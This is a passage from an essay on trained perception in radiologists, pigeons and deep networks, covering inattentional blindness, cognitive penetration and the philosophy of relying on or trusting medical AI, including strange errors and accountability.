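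Filtering out irrelevant objects such as a gorilla does no harm when experts examine fingerprints or lung scans, but they can also miss objects that matter. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a breast tumour about 9 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists missed the tumour and 15 missed the lymph nodes.

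The tumour and the lymph nodes were both relevant to a radiologist's job. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect problems other than the one they are looking for, and that hospitals typically expect them to report these. The radiologists in the study also knew how to recognize both problems. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

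The filter therefore depended on what the radiologists were searching for in that scan, not only on what they had learned to ignore over years of practice. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the tumour. Robson and Tangen's explanation works well for features that never matter, such as ridge thickness, but it can't justify missing a tumour.

Trained observers also miss things in ordinary practice. Hults and colleagues describe brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two others, who knew what kind of lesion to look for, found at least one lesion in 55.5 of the 60 on average. In another case, doctors overlooked a 15 cm piece of catheter inside a patient for 12 years, despite several X-rays and CT scans.

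Whether experts miss more than beginners seems to vary from task to task:

- In a video of an operation, 38 of 46 medical students noticed the patient's head moving, but only 13 of 31 anaesthetists did.
- In a video of a resuscitation, 13 of 43 experts noticed that the oxygen supply had come loose, compared with 11 of 56 people with little or no training.
- In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

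Some of these groups are too small to compare reliably. Hults and colleagues also point out that many of the medical studies told people to report anything abnormal, or included several surprises. Someone who has spotted one surprise may start looking for others, so these studies may not measure inattentional blindness in the strict sense, though missing a loose oxygen tube endangers the patient either way.

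Training can also draw attention to things a person has no reason to look for. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw chest X-rays that were irrelevant to their task. If one lung contained a nodule, their attention shifted towards that side. When the X-rays were upside down, it shifted in the opposite direction, which the researchers hadn't expected. People without medical training showed neither effect.

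### Why upside-down images are hard for experts

Turning an image upside down makes faces much harder to recognize, but most other things only a little harder. Nearly everyone is an expert at recognizing faces, and some studies have found an equally large effect in dog experts looking at dogs and in bird experts who can identify individual budgerigars. Many psychologists took this as evidence that the brain uses one general mechanism for all kinds of visual expertise.

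Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham tested this reasoning with artificial networks in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*. In people, the subject of the expertise, the amount of practice and the fineness of the distinctions all vary together, but in networks researchers can vary each one separately.

Yovel and colleagues started with a network that could recognize 500 kinds of object. They fine-tuned four copies of it, each on 30 classes with 100 images per class. One copy learned to tell apart kinds of object, one learned bird species, one learned people's faces, and one learned individual birds. The researchers then measured how well the similarity of the network's activity for two new images indicated whether both belonged to the same class.

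Inverting images lowered a network's performance only on the kind of image it had specialized in. For example, the network trained on faces did worse when faces were inverted, but the network trained on individual birds did not. The effect was large for faces and individual birds, and much smaller for species and everyday objects. Increasing the number of classes from 30 to 260 did not change the pattern for the three subjects with enough images, so fine distinctions seem to matter more than the amount of practice.

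Yovel and colleagues conclude that a system specialized for fine distinctions between upright images generalizes poorly to inverted ones. The networks were trained on images tilted by up to 40 degrees, but not on upside-down ones. This resembles perceptual narrowing in infants, who also become more skilled with familiar examples.

The experiment also undermines the argument for a single mechanism. Separate networks, each trained on one subject, produced the same inversion effect for faces and for birds. Similar inversion effects in people therefore don't show that the same part of the brain handles both, or that different parts do. Unlike these networks, a brain learns about faces, birds and everything else together, so the experiment shows only that separate mechanisms could produce similar effects in people.

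### Pigeons that recognize cancer

Tissue under a microscope has no right way up, so rotating it should matter less to a trained observer. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) found no significant drop in accuracy when they rotated slides that pigeons had learned to classify.

The pigeons had to distinguish benign from malignant breast tissue. Each bird trained on 12 slides of each kind, with 144 attempts a day. It pecked at the slide and then at one of two coloured buttons, and got a food pellet if it chose correctly. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days.

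Levenson and colleagues then mixed in slides that the birds had never seen. They gave food for either answer on these slides, so the birds couldn't learn from the test. Accuracy was 85% on the new slides and 87% on the familiar ones, so the birds had learned something general about the two kinds of tissue and hadn't just memorized 24 pictures.

The birds probably relied partly on colour and brightness, since the malignant samples tended to be darker. Four other birds trained on slides without these differences classified only about 70% of new slides correctly. Darkness can depend on how a laboratory stains its tissue, and all the slides came from one medical centre, so the birds might have done worse on slides from elsewhere.

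The birds did less well with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The table shows their accuracy on each type of mammogram during the last four days of testing.

| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tiny calcium deposits | 84% | 72% |
| Telling benign from malignant masses | 74% | 44% |

The pigeons trained on the masses for 80 days. Two of them reached about 80% accuracy on the training images, matching a panel of radiologists. But none of the birds did better than chance on new masses, which shows that they had memorized the old ones. If they had been tested only on familiar images, the two best pigeons would have seemed as accurate as the radiologists.

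The results with the slides show that a system can recognize clear cases of cancer without knowing anything about cells or disease. It needs a visible difference between the categories and someone who can label examples correctly. A pathologist supplied both by choosing fairly straightforward cases with known diagnoses.

The pigeons' mistakes show the limits of this kind of skill. They often misclassified a benign sample that was unusually dense with cells and a malignant one with unusually few, each of which looked more like the training slides from the other category. The liver experts could use their knowledge of how ultrasound works to recognize a misleading image and change which cues they relied on, which the pigeons had not been trained to do.

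### What makes an expert reliable

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed conditions for trusting expert intuition. The situation has to contain regular cues, and the expert needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also warned that feeling certain is not good evidence of being right.

Chick sexing meets these conditions unusually well. A given bump shape indicates the same sex in most chicks, and experts check the birds that trainees have sorted. Professionals who disagree about a chick can cut it open and look at its sex organs.

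The pigeon experiments show that prompt feedback isn't enough to teach a general rule. The birds received food immediately after correct answers in every task, yet they learned a general rule for the tissue slides and none for the breast masses. The number of training images was similar, at 24 slides and 20 mammograms. The most likely reason is that the cues were harder to find in the masses, which even radiologists often misjudge. With so few images, the birds may have found it easier to remember each one than to find a general cue. A more varied collection would have made remembering harder, and might have helped them find a general cue if one was visible to them.

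Feedback also has to be accurate. The beginners who graded livers were trained on the average opinion of five experts, so they would have learned any bias the experts shared. A network trained on radiologists' labels learns their mistakes in the same way.

Even with good feedback, people can get too little practice with rare cases. Someone who sorts a million chicks a year sees a type that occurs once in 100,000 only about ten times a year. This is probably why the sexers took years to gain the last few percentage points of accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would speed up learning, because trainees could compare similar examples side by side. None of the sexers they interviewed had seen such pictures.

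Marris and colleagues note that feedback in medical training is often late or missing. It is especially scarce for things nobody reported. A radiologist who reports a lung nodule may later hear what the biopsy found, but one who overlooks a breast tumour has no reason to think anything went wrong. This may be why experience didn't protect radiologists from missing the tumour in the chest scan. Hults and colleagues suggest having someone with different expectations or goals review the same case, which doesn't depend on the first person noticing the unexpected.

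Such misses also complicate comparisons between radiologists and networks. A network trained only to detect lung nodules can't report a breast tumour, so it would miss every one. A comparison that counts only nodules would leave out both these misses and the fact that 17 radiologists noticed the tumour.

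## Whether trained perception can be trusted, in people and in machines

A radiologist may see a nodule on a chest X-ray because years of practice have taught her to notice faint shadows, or because the referring doctor wrote "suspected cancer" on the request. The nodule may look just as real to her in both cases. Whether anyone should believe her depends partly on how she came to see it, and philosophers disagree about which of the influences on her perception matter.

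### When a belief shapes what someone sees

The philosopher Susanna Siegel gives the example of Jill, who believes that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes this as further evidence that he is angry. Siegel argues that it gives her belief no new support. Ransom explains in *Expert Knowledge by Perception* (2020) that this is because Jill would see anger whatever Jack's actual expression was.

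Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Jill starts out 60% sure that Jack is angry. If his face looked angry to her 80% of the time when he was angry and 10% of the time when he wasn't, seeing an angry face should make her 92% sure. If his face always looks angry to her, whether or not he is angry, she should stay at 60%. Her mistake is to react as if she were in the first situation when she is in the second.

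Some influences of belief are less harmful. Suppose our radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a nodule. The table compares her reading without referral notes to three ways that notes might change what she sees.

| | Nodules seen (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 80 | 90 | 89.0% |
| "Suspected cancer" makes faint nodules stand out | 90 | 90 | 90.0% |
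| "Suspected cancer" makes harmless shadows look like nodules | 95 | 450 | 54.5% |
| "Routine check" makes every lung look clear | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

Jack Lyons, another philosopher, judges such cases by reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. On Lyons's account, a belief's influence on perception is good if it makes perception more reliable and bad if it makes perception less reliable. The influence is therefore good in the second row and bad in the third. Siegel's test gives the same results. Without a note, the radiologist is 8 times as likely to see a nodule when one is there as when none is, but in the third row she is only 1.9 times as likely.

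The last row is harder for a reliabilist. The radiologist ignores the X-ray completely, just as Jill ignores Jack's face, but the radiologist is right 90% of the time because most of the patients are healthy. Counting correct answers would rank her method above an honest reading of the X-ray. A reliabilist can avoid that result by measuring reliability over a wider range of circumstances. In a clinic where half the patients have nodules, the radiologist without a note would be right 85% of the time, and the one who sees only clear lungs would be right 50% of the time. The vision-language model that called almost every animal four-legged needs the same kind of test.

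### Whether expertise is a slow version of the same thing

Our radiologist also read textbooks before she could see nodules. If the beliefs she got from them gradually changed what she sees, her expertise might have something in common with Jill's mistake, even if she is usually right.

Philosophers call the direct influence of beliefs, desires or expectations on perception cognitive penetration, or permeation. Stokes, in *Cognitive penetrability of perception*, defines it as a causal link from a cognitive state to an experience that stays within the mind. If wanting chocolate makes you go to the cupboard for some, your desire changes what you taste, but only through an action, so it doesn't count. Zenon Pylyshyn, who coined the term, also required that the change in perception make sense given the content of the belief. Without some such requirement, a definition can include too much. For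 example, believing that there is a monster under the bed raises your heart rate, but that doesn't make the heart a thinking organ.

In the 1980s Paul Churchland argued that long training lets beliefs influence perception. One of his examples was an experiment in which people wore lenses that made everything look upside down. Those who wore them constantly could act normally after little more than a week, while those who wore them occasionally still struggled. Jerry Fodor replied that the experiment showed only that the visual system adapts to new surroundings.

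Cecchi, in *Cognitive Penetration, Perceptual Learning, and Neural Plasticity*, accepts that Churchland's examples fail and offers a better one. In a 2002 experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, people practised with one eye for 1,760 trials. On each trial, a letter in the centre of the screen and three lines off to one side appeared together for 16 milliseconds, and people had to identify the letter and the orientation of the lines. A day later, they were better at judging the lines with the trained eye than with the other, and V1 responded more strongly to the lines. A follow-up experiment detected V1 activity from 44 milliseconds after the lines appeared, and found no sign of feedback from later brain areas at that stage. Cecchi argues that the intention to find the lines guided people's attention during practice, and that this attention reorganized V1.

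If so, a goal helped change early vision, but it's less clear that the content of a belief did. The instruction specified what to look for, but not how V1 should change to make the lines easier to see.

In *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, Burnston argues that a belief penetrates learning only if the person holds it beforehand and it is specific enough to describe what they learn to see. Suppose someone tells you that the "glunks" are on the left side of a room. This helps you learn to recognize glunks because you look in the right place, but it would help just as much whatever glunks looked like. Burnston calls such a belief a causal precursor. A description such as "large and green" is more specific, but it can only direct you to features you already see. It can't specify the finer distinction you have yet to learn.

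In one experiment that Burnston discusses, people learned to sort blended faces into two categories. Some explained afterwards that the faces in one category were "happier". They could presumably tell happy faces from unhappy ones before training, so this description can't account for what they learned. Our radiologist could likewise learn from a textbook to look for spiky edges, but she would still need many examples to see which edges matter.

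Arstila, in *Perceptual learning explains two candidates for cognitive penetration*, adds two reasons to separate perceptual learning from belief. Familiar objects affect visual processing within about 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for beliefs to intervene, and most learners can't say what they do differently after training. The speed shows that our radiologist isn't consulting her textbook knowledge when she sees a nodule, though that knowledge may still have played a part during her years of training. The dispute is also partly about what "cognition" means. Arstila cites a psychologist who found 15 definitions of it in textbooks.

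### What the radiologist's belief rests on

Ransom thinks the answer affects how we should judge experts. If textbook beliefs shaped what our radiologist sees, her belief that there is a nodule is only as well supported as those beliefs, and anyone checking her expertise would mainly have to check her theory. If practice with images shaped what she sees, her belief is immediately justified, meaning that her experience supports it directly rather than through another belief.

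Ransom argues for the second view, that patterns in the images drive the learning. In one study, people practised judging the orientation of invented objects called ziggerins. They also got better at telling the objects' shapes apart, although the task didn't require it and nobody had told them which differences to look for.

X-ray technicians see huge numbers of X-rays but usually don't learn to diagnose from them. In a 2006 study, five experienced technicians were not significantly better than eight novices at finding lung nodules. After six months of training in reading chest images, the same five were as accurate as eight experienced radiologists. This seems to show that exposure isn't enough and that beliefs about disease are necessary.

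Ransom replies that the technicians had learned different patterns. Their job is to produce good images, so they probably became experts at judging sharpness, contrast and the darkness of the film. This is plausible but, as Ransom acknowledges, untested. The study is also too small to show that the technicians had learned nothing about nodules. A course in reading images probably includes plenty of practice as well as facts, so it can't show whether the practice or the facts made the difference.

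A better experiment would give beginners the same labelled images but a false description of what to look for. Ransom imagines someone who wrongly believes that monarch and viceroy butterflies differ in their shade of orange. If that person still learned to tell them apart at a glance, they must have learned it from the images rather than the description. Ransom knows of no such experiment. The chick-sexing study is a reason for caution, because beginners improved sharply after about a minute with an instruction sheet. Ransom could answer that the sheet helped them learn to make an expert's judgements faster but didn't give them an expert's perception, because they were still checking features one by one and did not yet see a chick as male or female.

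Even if Ransom is right, the conclusion is about the source of our radiologist's justification, not its strength. The patterns in her training images can mislead her even when no belief influences what she sees. Suppose she trained at a hospital that rarely ordered biopsies for young patients, so few of their tumours were confirmed. She might come to see a shadow in an older lung as a tumour and the same shadow in a young lung as harmless, without believing that young people don't get cancer.

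Jenkin argues that perceptual experiences can be justified or unjustified, although philosophers often treat them as only justifying beliefs. In Jenkin's example, a chess master sees at once that a king has castled. The experience depends on stored information about which pieces belong together, much as one belief depends on others. The experience may therefore be justified if that information came from good evidence. If it came from a biased source, the fault may lie in the experience as well as in the conclusion someone draws from it.

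Stereotypes are the most serious example. Jenkin describes how media portrayals can lead people to associate black people with crime, and cites a 2004 study in which bringing crime to mind drew people's attention towards black faces. Someone affected this way may notice more suspicious behaviour among black people because they watch them more, which seems to confirm the stereotype. People can't directly choose which patterns their perception picks up, but Jenkin points out that they can choose what they look at, what they attend to and what they reward.

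For a patient deciding whether to believe our radiologist, which patients she learned from and how often she is right about patients like this one matter much more than whether her textbook knowledge affects what she sees. Jenkin's account leads to the first question and Lyons's to the second, and both questions also apply to a network.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Ransom mentions in a footnote that networks can learn to classify tumours from labelled images alone, which suggests that a learner doesn't need beliefs about disease. Something more than freedom from such beliefs must make a radiologist's perception trustworthy, because otherwise every network trained on labelled images would deserve as much trust as a radiologist.

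Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that good performance on images outside the training data matters but isn't enough to entitle scientists to rely on a deep learning network. Training often produces many networks with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. Unusual cases can also be more common in the world than a test suggests. And because a network's workings are hard to interpret, scientists can't easily tell where it will fail.

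Scientists also trust instruments because they understand how they work. They know how heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, and they know the theory behind a simulation's procedure. A network's procedure comes from training, and engineers can read every weight without being able to explain in medical terms why the answer is right. When scientists rely on each other's expertise, they assume that the expert is honest and follows the field's accepted practices. Duede concludes that neither justification applies to networks, so trust in a network needs its own.

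Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, objects to treating radiologists and AI so differently. People explain their own decisions poorly, yet we accept their explanations. Since the goal is an accurate reading, Mazurowski thinks we should have similar expectations of both, and a healthy mistrust of both. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects networks merely because they are opaque. It doesn't answer Duede's worry about where a good score stops being a reliable guide, because we know far more about how human readers fail than about how a new network will.

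### Errors that nobody expected

Suppose an oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and a network classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the network in 990. If their mistakes are independent, the network is right in 84% of the cases where they disagree. A simple reliabilist would therefore side with the network.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that the two records don't carry the same weight. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger sorts pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. After such a mistake, we would doubt whether he had ever known what he was talking about, even though his average accuracy had barely changed.

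Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one caused by a change in the input that people don't notice or that they consider irrelevant. The error must also strike people who know the right answer as wildly wrong. In the best-known case, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers have also collected many unaltered photographs that have the same effect. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that we don't need to account for the kinds of error doctors make, because we make similar errors ourselves and already know roughly what to expect, but that we have to investigate the kinds a network makes.

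Rathkopf and Heinrichs's leading example doesn't fit this argument well. Whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy is a yes-or-no question, and they doubt that an answer to such a question can be wildly wrong. The problem is more serious when a network chooses among hundreds of diagnoses and might call a brain tumour meningitis.

Strange errors are worrying for two separate reasons. First, they may do more harm. If each of the network's 10 errors does ten times as much harm as each of the oncologist's 50, the network does twice as much harm in total. That could be a good reason to prefer the oncologist, but it doesn't make the network's answer any less likely to be true. Second, strange errors may be a reason to doubt the network's answers. A bizarre mistake suggests that the network has been responding to something other than the disease, in which case its good record may not hold for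 different patients.

Human errors can be strange too. Most people would be surprised that radiologists searching for lung nodules often missed a large breast tumour. That error is now familiar because psychologists have studied inattentional blindness for decades. Researchers could also make many of a network's errors familiar by studying them, although a new version may make new ones.

To limit strange errors, Humphreys proposed counting a network as reliable only if none of its answers could be further than a fixed distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing can prove a network will always stay within that distance, and that the rule might reject an accurate network in favour of one that makes more mistakes, but ordinary ones.

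### A defence of reliabilism for algorithms

Humphreys went further and concluded that a single serious error can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable. No radiologist would meet that standard either. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that it requires more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

Durán judges an algorithm's reliability by how many answers it gets right, but also by technical tests, by whether it uses sound scientific concepts, and by scrutiny from scientists and the public. After a serious error, the first step is to rerun the algorithm under the same conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck. This test is of little use for many image classifiers, because they always give the same answer to the same image.

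If the error recurs, Durán asks which part of the evidence for reliability was at fault. Evidence may be good only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition system tested on bare faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should then suspend judgement until the masks come off or engineers adapt the system. The same response is appropriate when a chest X-ray network is moved to a hospital with a different scanner.

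Other evidence for trusting a network was inadequate from the start. Durán's example is a network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. It had no connection to any theory of crime, so its accuracy on a collection of photographs was the wrong evidence for trusting it, and users should revise their judgement. Similarly, the network that detected collapsed lungs partly by the presence of chest drains scored highly on patients with drains, but that was little evidence of how well it would do on untreated patients.

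Sometimes nobody thought to collect the evidence. NarxCare, a system that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán suggests that in such cases, scientific and public debate should take priority over other evidence, and that the community may still decide the algorithm is reliable.

This last step is the weakest part of the defence. If a community can overrule any error, no error can count against the algorithm. A safer response is to narrow the claim, so that NarxCare counts as reliable only for people whose records don't include prescriptions for animals. Durán makes a similar move elsewhere, in discussing an AI system that suggested an arthritis drug for COVID-19. The drug worked but could make other infections more dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán concludes that the system was still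 reliable for everyone else.

A narrower claim answers Humphreys and still takes account of his point. A serious error should remove confidence in every case that might share its cause, though not necessarily in everything the algorithm does. Until someone finds the cause, those cases may be a large share of the total.

### Relying on a pigeon

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, once said that "we should stop training radiologists" because networks would do the job better. Alvarado (2022), in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning*, argues that even if a pigeon were cheaper and more accurate than a radiologist, we wouldn't have sufficient reason to trust it in the way Hinton's view requires. Alvarado concludes that lower cost and greater accuracy aren't sufficient reason to trust a network in that way either, and adds that nobody has yet established that networks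 are as reliable as a medical device should be.

The comparison is less decisive than it sounds. The pigeons that learned to recognize breast cancer saw slides from only one medical centre, so there is reason to doubt that they would do as well elsewhere. But if pigeons had beaten pathologists at 50 hospitals for ten years, patients would die if hospitals refused to use them at all. People already rely on animals in medicine when the evidence is good enough, as with the dogs Jenkin mentions that are trained to smell low blood sugar in people with diabetes.

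But nobody thinks such a dog could replace a doctor. Alvarado's argument is stronger when it concerns replacement, because radiologists do more than detect disease. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, they spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. A patient may also want someone to answer for a mistake.

This is why some philosophers distinguish reliance from trust. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen uses a demanding notion of trust that is common in the philosophy of science, on which we can trust only those who can take responsibility for their actions and choices. On this view, you can rely on a bridge, but you can't accuse it of letting you down if it collapses. Joshua Hatherley applies the same distinction to medicine and holds that patients and doctors can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

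Rathkopf and Heinrichs reach a similar conclusion from several theories of trust. Some theories require goodwill, and others require that each side can come to trust the other. They also consider a theory designed for objects, under which trusting a climbing rope means no longer thinking about it. They reject this kind of trust as a goal for AI because the people who deploy AI ought to keep checking it.

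The distinction is useful as long as nobody confuses trustworthiness with accuracy. A conscientious radiologist who accepts full responsibility can still miss a tumour that a network might find, even though the network can't be responsible for anything. Patients have reason to want both an accurate reading and a responsible person, which can come from different sources.

### Which grounds for trust carry over to a network

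Of the reasons for trusting people's perception, a track record carries over to machines most easily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people usually trust a machine based on their experience of using it, whereas they also trust clinicians for their training and knowledge. But experience reveals little about rare errors. A network that makes dangerous mistakes on 1 in 1,000 scans has about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out that error rate. A record also applies only to similar conditions. Works in Progress reports that radiology models beat people on standard tests but struggle to do as well in hospitals.

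Good evidence of a network's track record would come from tests on unselected patients at hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Researchers would count errors separately for people with and without the disease, so that a network couldn't score well by calling everyone healthy. They would also report results for each major group of patients and repeat the test after any change of scanner or software.

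Knowing how someone was trained gives a different kind of reason to trust their perception. A patient can assume that a qualified radiologist has seen thousands of varied cases and passed the same examinations as other radiologists. Developers can keep a far more complete record of a network's training, down to every image and label. But networks or people can learn different things from the same images, as Ransom's explanation of the X-ray technicians implies, and a network may have learned to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Researchers therefore also need experiments on what the network learned. Its answer should change when they add a realistic lesion to an image, but not when they add or remove a drain.

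A radiologist may learn from a biopsy that she was wrong, but a network with fixed weights learns from the result only if developers collect it and retrain the network, which can damage features that were working well. Judging whether the network can be trusted would require a study that follows patients long enough to reveal missed disease, including patients whose scans the network classified as normal. Developers would then have to show that each update corrected the intended errors without causing others.

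To make a network's errors predictable, researchers would need to study them as psychologists have studied people's. A list of past failures is a start, but errors are easy to explain afterward. For a convincing test, researchers would write down in advance which kinds of image will cause mistakes, then try the network on new patients. If most of the mistakes involved those kinds of image, doctors would know when to look more carefully. If many involved other kinds, the network's average accuracy would deserve less weight, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue.

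A good expert also knows when to ask for help. A network can be used in a similar way if its confidence score is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a network misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores go to a radiologist. If those 200 include 40 of the mistakes, the error rate on the other 800 falls from 5% to 1.25%. If they include only 10, the rate stays at 5%, and the score is no more useful than choosing 200 scans at random.

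Developers can measure this directly, but they have to include scans unlike the training images, because the panda example shows that a network can be very confident and completely wrong. An expert's feeling of certainty is also a poor guide to accuracy.

The radiologist has to judge the network's limits too. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology*, the medical AI executive Nina Kottler asks how to ensure that a radiologist accepts the network's answer whenever it is right and dismisses it whenever it is wrong. Suppose the network misses 5% of tumours and a radiologist reading alone would find 60% of those. Together they could miss only 2%, but if she always defers to the network, they still miss 5%. Testing the radiologist and the network separately can't show which will happen, so researchers have to test them together.

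A network can't be held accountable for its errors, though the people who build, approve and use it can. Responsibility may be hard to assign when one company develops a network, another group fine-tunes it and a hospital uses it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that people are usually to blame only for harm they could have foreseen, and nobody may have been able to foresee a strange error. But they say developers can still be at fault for careless testing or for hiding the risk of strange errors from patients.

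Evidence of accountability would therefore concern institutions, not the network's accuracy. Before a hospital used the network, a contract or law would have to settle who investigates errors, who can switch the network off and who compensates patients. Records would also have to show that these people act when something goes wrong. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend that compensation shouldn't depend on finding someone to blame, so that a patient harmed by an unforeseeable error can still receive it.
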